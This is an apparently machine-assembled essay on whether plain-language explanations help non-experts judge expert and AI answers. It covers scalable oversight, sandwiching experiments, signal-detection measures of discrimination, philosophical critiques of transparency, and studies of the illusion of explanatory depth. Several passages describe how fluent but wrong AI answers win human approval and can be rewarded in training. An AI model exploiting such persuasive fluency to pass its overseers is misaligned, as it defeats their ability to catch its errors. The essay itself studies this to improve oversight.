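# Does putting expert explanations into plain language help or mislead non-expert evaluators?

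## The question and how to measure an answer

People often have to decide whether an expert is right about something they could not work out themselves, as patients do with doctors, jurors with forensic witnesses, and many people now with AI systems. One proposed aid is a plain-language rule, which would require the expert or AI system to explain a conclusion in words a person without training can follow. The rule works only if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It could help because people cannot check an explanation they cannot read, but an explanation that is easy to read can still be wrong.

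Two replies to a patient's question, printed side by side in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), show the difficulty. The patient asked on HealthTap, an online service where doctors answer questions, whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor answered no. The trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is a tube between the ribs that draws out the air around the lung so that the lung can expand again. A language model replied that the surgery might help, but with no guarantee.

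Suppose someone with no medical training has to accept or reject the model's reply, seeing only the reply and a reason for it. To take an invented example, the technical version of the reason might be "resection of emphysematous parenchyma reduces the alveolar air leak into subcutaneous tissue", and the plain version "taking out the diseased part of the lung leaves less air to escape under the skin". Both make the same claim, but the plain one is far easier to follow, so a reader may well find it more convincing. Plain wording could also protect the reader from confusing two conditions that have "emphysema" in their names. One is a lung disease that surgeons do sometimes treat by removing lung tissue, and a reader who sees the other described as "air under the skin" is less likely to mix them up.

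A novice evaluator must judge whether an answer is correct without the training to work it out alone. Shekar and colleagues put 96 online participants in roughly that position. Four physicians first graded the accuracy of 150 AI replies to HealthTap questions. Each participant then read ten replies from a mixed pool, without knowing who or what had written them. Participants called 95% of the accurate AI replies valid, and 87% of the inaccurate ones. They also rated how well they understood each reply on a scale of one to five, averaging 4.58 for the accurate replies and 4.48 for the inaccurate ones. The label "inaccurate" is loose, because a reply could receive it for several "maybe" grades without a single "no", and newer models have long surpassed the one that wrote the replies. Still, how well participants felt they understood a reply barely differed between those the physicians had judged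 accurate and those they had not.

### Why untrained people do the checking

Situations like this are now common. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that some people use chatbots to diagnose themselves or learn more about lab results, and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful. Their judgment may not be reliable. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, points out that lay users are not trained to weigh one possible diagnosis against another or judge how reliable a reply is, so they have few independent grounds for checking it.

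Workplaces have a version of the same problem. Generative systems produce work far faster than people can check it, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy*. Some organisations have responded by having one AI model audit another, but people still approve AI output and act on it. They also rate it, and developers use such ratings to train models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters approve a persuasive wrong answer, the training rewards the model for producing more like it.

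The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, add that the supervision should keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance. That condition makes the problem difficult to study, because people who cannot tell whether the model is right also cannot tell whether the supervision worked.

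Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people, the non-experts, and less capable than another, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the result. For example, non-programmers might try to get from a coding model what software engineers could get from it, or people who speak only English might supervise translation into French. Cotra also guessed at what would help the non-experts, including models that explain technical terms and models that explain their choices "in simpler terms that connect to things the human overseers understand". This is an early statement of the plain-language rule, which Cotra offered as a hunch to test.

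Bowman and colleagues ran a first, relaxed version of the test. Non-experts answered 100 hard multiple-choice exam questions with the help of a chatbot, and the known exam answers stood in for the experts. Participants and the chatbot each got 57% right alone, though the chatbot got 66% with the best prompting method. Together they got 75%. Participants' average confidence also rose, from 54% to 80%, but their calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, got worse. The average gap between the two doubled from 6 to 12 points. (On a second task, answering questions about a long story in five minutes, both accuracy and calibration improved.) Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to challenge them. Participants recommended asking the chatbot to define technical terms and supply individual facts before asking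 for help with the whole question. One wrote that this kept them from being primed to believe false answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that the accuracy gain is less encouraging for oversight than it looks. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one turn with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Some of the gain could come from participants answering the questions they knew and otherwise going along with the model, which requires no skill at spotting its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, along with a model that was right 75% of the time. Participants improved from 55% to 71%, but would have done better by copying the model every time.

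Sandwiching is still used. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who lack the software expertise to check what a model builds for them, and expert evaluators grade the outcome.

### What the rule can require

"Say it in plain language" can mean at least three instructions, with different effects on someone trying to catch an error.

One way to put an explanation into plain language is to replace its technical words. The HealthTap doctor did this by writing "collapsed lung" and putting "pneumothorax" in brackets. The claim stays the same and more people can read it. Medicine has reference works for this, such as the Consumer Health Vocabulary, which maps medical terms to everyday ones. *Am I eligible?* (2025), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, distinguishes this kind of substitution from summarising or simplifying a text, the usual aim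 when people rewrite medical material for the public.

Another way is to shorten the explanation. "You need a drain, not an operation" is a fair short version of the doctor's reply, but it leaves out where the air comes from and the warning that the swelling can take days to go down even after the lung has expanded. The short version is quicker to read, but it gives the reader fewer claims to check.

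The rule can also mean spelling out missing steps. An expert may go straight from "collapsed lung" to "chest drain" because colleagues can fill in the steps between. A layperson needs to hear that air has leaked out of the lung, that it presses on the lung from outside, and that removing it gives the lung room to expand. This makes the explanation longer, but it also gives the evaluator more places to notice that something does not fit, provided a layperson can assess the added steps.

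An ordinary "plain" rewrite usually cuts some material from an explanation and spells out other parts in more detail. If people then judge answers more or less accurately, an experiment that compares only the original with the rewrite cannot show which change was responsible.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Claims that plain language "works" can refer to four separate outcomes.

Comprehension is how much of the explanation the evaluator understands. Researchers can measure it by asking questions about the content. Asking people whether they understood is a weaker method because it only measures whether they feel they did. An evaluator can fully understand an explanation that is wrong.

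Confidence is how sure the evaluator is of the verdict. High confidence is good when the verdict is right, so calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) matters more than how high the confidence is.

Acceptance is the share of all answers that the evaluator accepts as correct. Measures of trust and agreement are treated here as measures of acceptance. Higher acceptance is good or harmful depending on whether most of the answers are right, so the acceptance rate means little unless we know how many were correct.

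Discrimination is how well the evaluator separates correct answers from wrong ones. To measure it, researchers have to show people both kinds and count the verdicts on each separately. These counts give two error measures. The first is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. The second is false trust, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) define in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

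Suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers, 50 correct and 50 wrong. Without explanations, the evaluator accepts 30 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. With explanations, those numbers rise to 40 and 35.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 25 | 35 |
| Acceptance | 55% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 55% | 55% |
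| False acceptance rate | 50% | 70% |
| False trust | 45% | 47% |

A survey of this evaluator would make the explanations look successful, because the evaluator accepts 20 more answers with them. Accuracy is unchanged, because ten of those extra answers are correct and ten are wrong. False trust has barely changed, although the evaluator now accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead of half. Palod and colleagues also point out that an evaluator can minimize false trust by rejecting everything, which is another weakness of using it as the only measure.

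Accuracy can also mislead when most of the answers are right. If the same evaluator sees 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and accepts each kind at the same rates as before, explanations raise accuracy from 59% to 75%, while false trust stays near 9%. The evaluator is no better at spotting errors, only more willing to accept answers, most of which are correct. Accepting every answer unread would score 90%. Palod and colleagues made exactly half of the AI answers in their experiment wrong because any kind of explanation would look good with a near-perfect AI.

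Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two things that accuracy mixes together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Let H be the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts and F the false acceptance rate, and let z convert a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then:

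- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures discrimination, and is 0 for someone who cannot tell right from wrong at all;
- the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much it takes to get a yes, and falls below 0 for someone inclined to accept.

In the example with 50 answers of each kind, d′ rises from 0.25 to 0.32, which could easily be chance with only 100 answers. The criterion falls from −0.13 to −0.68, so nearly all of the explanations' effect was to make evaluators more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking in these terms, finds that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

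Experiments have found this pattern in people. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 participants decide whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with an AI recommendation and some without. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no more stable than other participants'.

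More detailed explanations can also make evaluators stricter. Chen and colleagues tested five AI models, not people, as auditors of restaurant recommendations, and attached more or less detailed accounts of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. The auditors caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail, partly because they were always shown the evidence against each error. But they rejected more correct recommendations when the accounts were longer. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

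Average accuracy can also hide harm. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind, whose team builds an AI assistant for human fact-checkers, explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that fact-checkers may be more accurate overall with the assistant but may do worse than they would alone when the assistant is wrong.

The first thing to establish about each study below is which of the four outcomes the researchers measured. Work on the easiness effect, the finding that readers of easier science texts agree more with their claims, mostly measures acceptance. Experiments that train models to give easy-to-check answers come closer to measuring discrimination, because the judges see right and wrong answers and have to tell them apart.

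## Theoretical arguments for and against requiring plain language

Rewriting an explanation in everyday words adds no facts about the case and may lose some, so it is not obvious how a rewrite could help anyone catch a wrong answer. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, makes this doubt precise and shows why it does not settle the question for human readers.

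### What a translation can add

Let Y stand for whether the expert's answer is correct, E for the expert's technical explanation, and P for the plain version. The mutual information I(Y;E) measures how much reading E reduces uncertainty about Y, averaged over many cases. If half of all answers are correct, an evaluator starts with one bit of uncertainty, and an explanation that always revealed whether the answer was correct would remove all of it.

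Now suppose the translator works only from E and knows nothing else about the case. For someone who has fully taken in E, P then has nothing more to reveal about Y, so I(Y;P|E) = 0. There are two ways to add up what both texts reveal together, starting with E or starting with P:

I(Y;E) + I(Y;P|E) = I(Y;P) + I(Y;E|P)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so

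I(Y;P) ≤ I(Y;E).

This is the data-processing inequality. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), an essay on machine learning, loosely states it as "post-processing cannot increase information" and adds that information is lost when different messages become the same message. In the lung example, one technical explanation might refer to air in the tissue under the skin and another to damaged air sacs inside the lung. If the translator writes "trapped air" for both, the reader can't tell which condition the surgery is meant to treat. The term I(Y;E|P) measures that loss. It is the part of simplification loss (content that a plain rewrite drops, blurs or distorts) that bears on whether the answer is correct.

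In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a matching result about decisions. They imagine an ideal agent who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each outcome and always picks the best action. An explanation computed from material the agent already has does not improve the agent's expected performance. The proof rests on David Blackwell's theorem about "garbling". A garbled signal is one that somebody could produce from the original without knowing the truth, and an ideal agent can't do better with it than with the original in any decision task. Guo and colleagues write about explanations of AI predictions, such as highlighted words, but a plain version (P) made only from the expert explanation (E) is also a garbling of E. An ideal reader who has E gains nothing from P, and one who gets P instead of E can do no better than with E.

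A reader with limited knowledge can learn more from a reworded text even if the rewording adds no facts. For example, someone who knows no Hungarian learns nothing from a Hungarian medicine leaflet but a good deal from an English translation. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing power can use. By this measure, processing can create information, which violates the data-processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure of what a limited observer can learn from data. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) compares useful computation to getting rid of a haystack and leaving only the needle. These are theories of computation, and they show only that a limited reader can gain from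 P. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual readers do.

Guo and colleagues describe one kind of limited reader, a "misinformed agent" who takes in a noisier signal than the one on the page. A novice reading a technical text fits this description. Translating the text into plain language loses some information, and the novice loses some more when reading the translation. Plain language helps if this combined loss is smaller than the loss from reading the technical text, and it may be far smaller.

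Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments fits this account. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, and highlighting words that influenced an AI model's output raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations added little information to their own judgments, and accuracy changed by at most 2 points. In the hotel task, however, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so much of the 10-point gain may have come from something other than the information in the highlights.

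The inequality holds only if the translator works from E alone, and real translators often draw on other knowledge. A physician rewriting the lung explanation might notice that it confuses two conditions and add a warning. P would then contain information that E lacked, in effect a second opinion. P can also be more informative than E when the expert writes the plain version directly and spells out steps missing from E.

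Writers can also choose words to persuade. Suppose a writer drafts several plain versions and keeps the one that readers find most convincing. If the writer doesn't know whether the answer is right, P still cannot carry more information than E, but the chosen version is more likely to be one in which any flaw is hard to see. If the writer does know, and takes special care to smooth over wrong answers, the wording depends directly on Y and the premise fails. An ideal reader who knew of this habit could treat smooth prose as a warning, but an ordinary reader would probably find it reassuring.

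### A break-even point

Some invented numbers show how much a translation can lose before it does harm. Suppose 90% of wrong answers come with a technical explanation that contains a visible flaw, such as a step that does not follow. Novices notice 20% of flaws in technical prose and 60% of flaws in plain prose, and a share k of the flaws survives translation. The share of wrong answers that novices catch is then:

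- with the technical text, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18;
- with the plain text, 0.9 × k × 0.6 = 0.54k.

Plain language helps if 0.54k is greater than 0.18, so k must exceed one third. This assumes that novices wrongly reject correct answers equally often with both texts.

| Flaws that survive translation | Wrong answers caught, technical text | Wrong answers caught, plain text |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 54% |
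| Two thirds | 18% | 36% |
| One third | 18% | 18% |
| One fifth | 18% | 11% |

The 90% cancels out, so the threshold is the ratio of the two noticing rates, 20/60, or one third. It is much higher for readers who can already follow the technical version. For a specialist who notices 80% of flaws in technical prose and 85% in plain prose, k would have to exceed 94%. The same translation could therefore help novices and hurt specialists, which is a reason to keep the technical text available.

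Giving evaluators both the expert text and a plain version has its own risk. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that extra information never hurts someone who uses it optimally, because they can ignore it, but that people may misread or overweight it. A novice might read only the plain version and take the presence of the expert text as a sign of rigour.

The share k is a share of flaws, not words, so a rewrite can cut four fifths of a text and keep the flaw, or cut one qualifying clause and lose it. Audits of real simplified texts give some idea of how much detail is lost, but they cannot be used to estimate k unless the auditors know which details would have exposed an error.

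False alarms can also cancel the benefit of plain language. Suppose two thirds of flaws are still present in the plain version, so that novices catch 36% of wrong answers instead of 18%. Because they can now follow the explanation, they also raise more mistaken objections, and reject 28% of correct answers instead of 10%. If half the answers are correct, their accuracy is 54% with either text.

The example also assumes that the rule doesn't change the expert's answers and that readers of plain prose keep looking for flaws. Philosophers have given reasons to doubt both assumptions.

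### How the rule could change what experts say and do

In the BBC Reith Lecture *Trust and Transparency*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit the deception and deliberate misinformation that undermine trust. People who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth", and employers may write bland, uninformative references. O'Neill was discussing publicity in general, not wording, but the bland reference shows that a text can be easy to follow and still give almost no help in deciding whether the candidate is any good.

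C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that public transparency distorts what experts say and do, because it requires them to justify their actions to non-experts. Many of their actual reasons are inaccessible to non-experts, so experts come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can grasp.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that experts' reasons are often inaccessible to non-experts. Some reasons are fully explicit but take training to assess, such as a statistician's judgment that a colleague tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. Others are hard to put into words. For example, a skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs immediate attention from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact. Experts who may use only reasons that fit into an explicit argument can't make full use of this skill.

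How experts respond depends on how closely outsiders can check them. If checks are loose, experts can go on as before and invent a reason for the record. A doctor might act on trained instinct and then write something on the form that fits the official criteria. Tighter checks may lead experts to take only actions they can defend in public, and in time they may come to think in those public terms. Nguyen illustrates the pressure with the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that helps fund theatre. Critics in Congress who suspected favouritism complained that the productions it funded had done badly at the box office. The agency could have answered that a play was daring or brilliant, but people without expertise in theatre could not have told whether that was a sincere judgment or a favour to a friend. Under such pressure, an agency might first rule out plays that will not sell,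 and later start choosing plays for their likely sales.

Invented reasons are the worse outcome for a novice evaluator. If the plain explanation has little to do with why the expert gave the answer, finding no flaw in it is poor evidence that the answer is right. Limiting experts to answers that outsiders can follow can also make the experts less accurate. In the earlier example, suppose an expert is right 90% of the time when unrestricted and 80% of the time under this rule. Out of 100 answers without the rule, 10 are wrong, and novices who catch 18% of those accept about eight. With the rule, 20 are wrong. Even if the plain version preserves every flaw and novices catch 54% of the wrong answers, three times the earlier rate, they accept about nine, one more than without the rule.

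Nobody knows whether a plain-language rule would reduce experts' accuracy that much. Most of Nguyen's cases involve numbers that displaced judgment. For much of its history, Charity Navigator rated US charities mainly on how little they spent on overhead, and charities responded by running with too few staff. The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis to defend itself when members of Congress accused it of favouring some districts. A plain explanation leaves more room for judgment than a score does. The paediatrician can write that the baby is limp and will not make eye contact, and that in the doctor's experience this combination is serious. That is honest and easy to follow, although it is incomplete and a layperson cannot check the part about experience. Nguyen's argument is therefore strongest against a rule that lets experts act only on reasons a layperson accepts.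 It is weaker against a rule that asks for a plain account alongside the technical one, though such a rule still demands reasons, which Nguyen considers more intrusive than demanding results.

### Why experts should still have to explain

If experts never have to explain themselves, nobody outside the field can hold them to account. Nguyen accepts this and calls the result a trade-off. Transparency exposes incompetence, corruption and bias, and outsiders find it very hard to tell a corrupt decision from one that rests on subtle reasons. An official who gives grants to old friends can claim, just as an honest official can, that the public would not understand the work.

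In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that when governments use machine learning to reach decisions, citizens who cannot see how these systems work cannot scrutinise the state's power over them. But Pamuk also argues that two common kinds of explanation, disclosing how a system works and telling people what would have changed their result, leave the public dependent on experts and officials. An explanation can be easy for each individual to follow and still give the public no means of challenging the people who run the system.

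Simplifying can be a way to avoid scrutiny. Alfred Moore (2018) discusses "well-leading" speech, in which experts simplify to bring a lay audience to the right conclusion. It relies on some deception, because it stops working once the experts admit what they are doing. It also needs an audience that already trusts the experts, and it can badly damage their credibility if they seem to have dodged demands for openness. Experts can reduce this problem by stating what a plain explanation leaves out and providing the technical version with it.

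One alternative is to let other experts do the checking. Nguyen discusses the philosopher Philip Kitcher's proposal for this, called "indirect calibration". Laypeople can see that bridges stay up, so they have grounds to trust engineers. Engineers can judge materials scientists, who can judge physicists, and so on into fields that no layperson could assess. This works only where the chain begins with a success that anyone can recognise, and people may pick the wrong sign of success, as donors did with overhead. The public also has to trust each group of experts in the chain, and experts close enough to a field to understand it may share the interests of the people they are checking.

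Nguyen allows that transparency is easier to justify when the layperson knows something the expert does not. For example, patients know what they want from a treatment, even when their doctors better understand what it does to the body. Similarly, the developers of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, are not authorities on fairness. In the lung case, a patient may be unable to judge whether surgery would stop the air leak, but can judge whether an uncertain benefit is worth an operation. To do so, the patient needs a plain account of the likely benefits and risks, whether or not it helps them check the doctor's medical reasoning.

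O'Neill still wanted experts to be checked. In a later lecture in the same BBC series, she called for more intelligent forms of accountability and more attention to limiting deception. For a plain-language rule, this suggests that a second expert should compare the plain version with the reasons the first expert actually relied on. That check could catch invented reasons and flaws that the translation had hidden.

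### When an explanation feels clear

Even when the expert is honest and the translation is faithful, the reader may stop checking too soon. In *The seductions of clarity* (2021), Nguyen argues that people have more to decide than they have time to investigate, so they use a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough about something. Confusion prompts them to keep thinking until the matter feels clear. However, the feeling can arrive before the understanding does, and someone who wants to mislead can produce it on purpose. Such a person has an advantage over an honest explainer, who has to be accurate as well as clear, because a misleading account only has to feel clear before the reader reaches the flaw.

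Nguyen draws on psychological research into fluency, the ease with which people take in information. People are more likely to believe a statement in a legible font, for example, or one they have encountered before. Nguyen cites an analysis by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who conclude that relying on fluency works well when people encounter more true statements than false ones. But that is mainly a reason to accept statements in general. A novice evaluator has to pick out the wrong answers, and fluency helps with that only if right answers are easier to read than wrong ones. A rule that makes every explanation easy to read could weaken any connection between ease and correctness.

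In the break-even example, clarity would lower the 60% noticing rate. If half the readers who would have spotted a flaw in the plain text stop reading critically before they reach it, the rate drops to 30%. Plain language then helps only if more than two thirds of flaws survive translation.

Nguyen presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, and the main examples, conspiracy theories and institutional metrics, are whole systems of thought rather than single explanations. The account also gives a reason to favour plain language, because if confusion keeps people thinking, a plain version that exposes a gap should make them look harder. After reading the plain reason for the lung surgery, a patient may well ask how air gets from the lung to the skin. The technical version might confuse the same patient at every word and leave them unable to tell which confusion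 matters. Nguyen recommends that people become suspicious of ideas that are effortless and seem to explain everything. That might make them more cautious, but if they become suspicious of all plain explanations, they will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that the feeling of understanding is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Many scientists have had the feeling and been wrong, such as Ptolemy, who was certain that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. Trout traces much of the feeling to two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight bias. In a 1977 experiment on overconfidence, people picked the more frequent of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency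 to think, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were. Asked later to recall their estimates, people remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Three to six months after the trips, 84% showed the bias.

Hindsight matters because an evaluator usually sees the answer and the explanation together. Trout suggests a demonstration in which you tell someone that a person in need is more likely to get help from any one bystander when more bystanders are present, wait for the listener to explain why this is obvious, and then reveal that research found the opposite. The listener can explain the false finding without jargon, and the explanation feels fine.

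The evidence on overconfidence comes from factual questions, and Trout infers that the same is true of explanations. Confidence still has some value, since being right 73% of the time is far better than guessing. A feeling of understanding helps an evaluator only to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. If 80% of correct explanations and 70% of incorrect ones produced the feeling, an evaluator who started out 50% sure that an answer was right should be only 53% sure after having it. For the patients' questions on HealthTap, accurate and inaccurate replies likewise received nearly equal ratings of understanding.

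Trout allows that people judge their own accuracy well when they already have a good theory of the subject, but novices by definition do not have one. Nguyen replies that ignoring the feeling of understanding may suit scientists, who can test an explanation over years, but not people who must decide today and need some way to know when to stop inquiring.

A middle course is to ask evaluators to test an explanation before accepting it. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, a paper in the philosophy of science, treats explanations as tools for generating new predictions. An evaluator could work out what else should be true if the explanation is right, and then check whether it is. For instance, if air leaking from a collapsed lung is causing the swelling, a scan should normally show the collapse. A patient can follow that reasoning in plain words and ask the doctor about the scan. The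 test is less useful when the only prediction is that the treatment will work, because the patient would have to undergo the surgery to find out.

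## Studies of how well people judge their own understanding

The easiest way to test a plain-language explanation is to ask readers whether they understood it. Psychologists have spent more than two decades studying how accurate these answers are, mostly by asking people how well they understand zippers, can openers and other everyday things. They have found that people often think they know how something works until they have to explain it.

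### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. They also devised the test that most later researchers have used. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion and memory, describes the test's steps. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as how a zipper works. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation and then rated their understanding again. In the full procedure, they also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

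People rated their own understanding lower after they tried to explain. Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone* that their first ratings averaged around the middle of the scale. Mills and Keil (2004) found this illusion of understanding in children too. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies (with plans fixed in advance) of 607 participants in total. They tested whether power makes the illusion worse and found only a small effect.

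Thinking hard about a topic does not seem enough to lower people's ratings of their own understanding. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, asked 100 people to rate their understanding of eight mental disorders, including depression and schizophrenia. Half then explained each disorder, and their average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31. The other half listed as many characteristics of each disorder as they could, and their average barely changed, from 2.97 to 3.02. Someone can know many symptoms of depression without being able to say how they develop, and listing the symptoms doesn't reveal that gap.

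This matters for testing plain explanations because many comprehension checks resemble the listing task. Suppose a leaflet explains that a drug relieves pain by blocking a signal between nerves. A reader who can repeat "it blocks a signal" may feel and appear well informed without knowing which signal it is or why blocking it would help. Asking the reader to write out each step from taking the drug to feeling less pain would be a harder test.

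### Topics on which people judge themselves better

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their grasp of causal mechanisms much more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as how to cook pasta). Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe this overrating as absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and stories. If general overconfidence explained these results, ratings should have fallen by similar amounts on all these topics.

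A plausible reason for the difference is that people can check some kinds of knowledge on the spot. Someone who claims to know the capital of Peru can try to recall it, but someone who claims to know how a zipper works may picture one opening and closing and mistake the picture for an explanation. Other proposed explanations include that people look at a device's visible parts and forget the hidden ones, or that they think about the device so abstractly that they don't notice the gaps in their understanding.

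People may also confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a 2024 paper, points out that English uses the same words for both. Someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. As the paper's title indicates, people report less understanding when a question is clearly about mechanism. Patients who are asked in a survey whether they understand "how the treatment works" may therefore answer the easier question of whether they know what it does.

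The contrast suggests that readers of a plain text can judge their understanding of procedures better than their understanding of explanations. They can probably tell whether they know how to take a medicine, but they are less likely to notice that they don't know why it works. Unfortunately, novice evaluators rely mostly on knowledge of why things work when they decide whether a medical conclusion follows from the reasons given.

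People's ratings also depend on how well they think anyone understands the subject. In another experiment, Zeveney and Marsh had 50 people rate their understanding of devices before and after explaining them, and 49 do the same for mental disorders. Ratings fell in both groups, but less for disorders, which people had rated lower to begin with. After the explanations, the two groups' ratings no longer differed significantly. Participants also thought that society understands disorders less well than devices (3.55 out of 7, against 4.42). Those who rated society's understanding higher tended to rate their own higher too, but they answered the questions about society only after writing their explanations, which may have influenced the answers.

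So a patient may be more cautious about psychiatry than about a field like surgery, where they assume the experts know what they are doing. That caution would help if psychiatric explanations were also wrong more often. Within a single field, it doesn't help the patient tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Explaining one thing lowers ratings of others

The usual account of these results is that trying to explain how a zipper works shows people what they don't know about zippers. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking people to explain one thing and then re-rate their understanding of everything, including things they hadn't explained. If explaining reveals only a gap in knowledge of the thing explained, failing to explain a zipper should not change how well people think they understand snow.

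They ran three preregistered online experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants. The first two used six devices, such as a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. The third mixed two devices with snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. In the second and third experiments, a control group typed a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far average ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

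| Experiment | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | Control group, no explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | no control group |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People's ratings of their own understanding fell at least as much for items they hadn't explained as for the one they had. After trying to explain a speedometer, for example, people claimed to know less about snow. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that the drop is larger for unexplained items, because it varied a lot from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained how speedometers work, or how snow forms, then felt they understood that item slightly better and the others less well.

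In the second experiment, people in the control group, who had only copied out a paragraph, also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as people who had explained an item. Being asked the same question twice may make people think they exaggerated the first time, or it may give them longer to reflect. Beyond the control group's fall, explaining an item lowered that item's rating by 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. The 0.17-point difference only just reached statistical significance, on a one-tailed test. Studies without a control group have probably overstated the effect of explaining.

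Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people repeat a test, is another possible explanation for the drop in ratings. Wilson discusses it as a rival to the usual account in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. It could explain why someone who first gave a 7 later gives a 6. But it should also raise the ratings of people who first gave a 1, so on its own it would not lower a whole group's average.

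Wilson also criticises Meyers and colleagues for having participants re-rate all six items together on one page, which may have encouraged them to adjust the ratings as a set. In the original procedure, people re-rated only the item they had just explained. In Wilson's own experiment, participants explained six devices and re-rated twelve, and ratings again fell more for the unexplained devices. A second experiment suggests that some of the effect lasts for a week and extends to devices they had not seen before, whereas Meyers and colleagues had expected it to be short-lived.

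These results cast some doubt on the usual account. If failing to explain a zipper makes people doubt what they know about snow, they may have become less confident in their knowledge generally without learning much about their grasp of zippers. They may not even have to fail. Meyers and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do, produced a similar fall in people's ratings of how well they understood other things.

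*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis that followed up this work, supports part of the old account. Across six preregistered experiments, ratings again fell for items that participants had not explained. ChatGPT then graded the written explanations. Ratings fell more when a person's first rating had been too high for the quality of their explanation, but only for the item they had explained. The thesis concludes that trying to explain something shows people gaps in their knowledge of it and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

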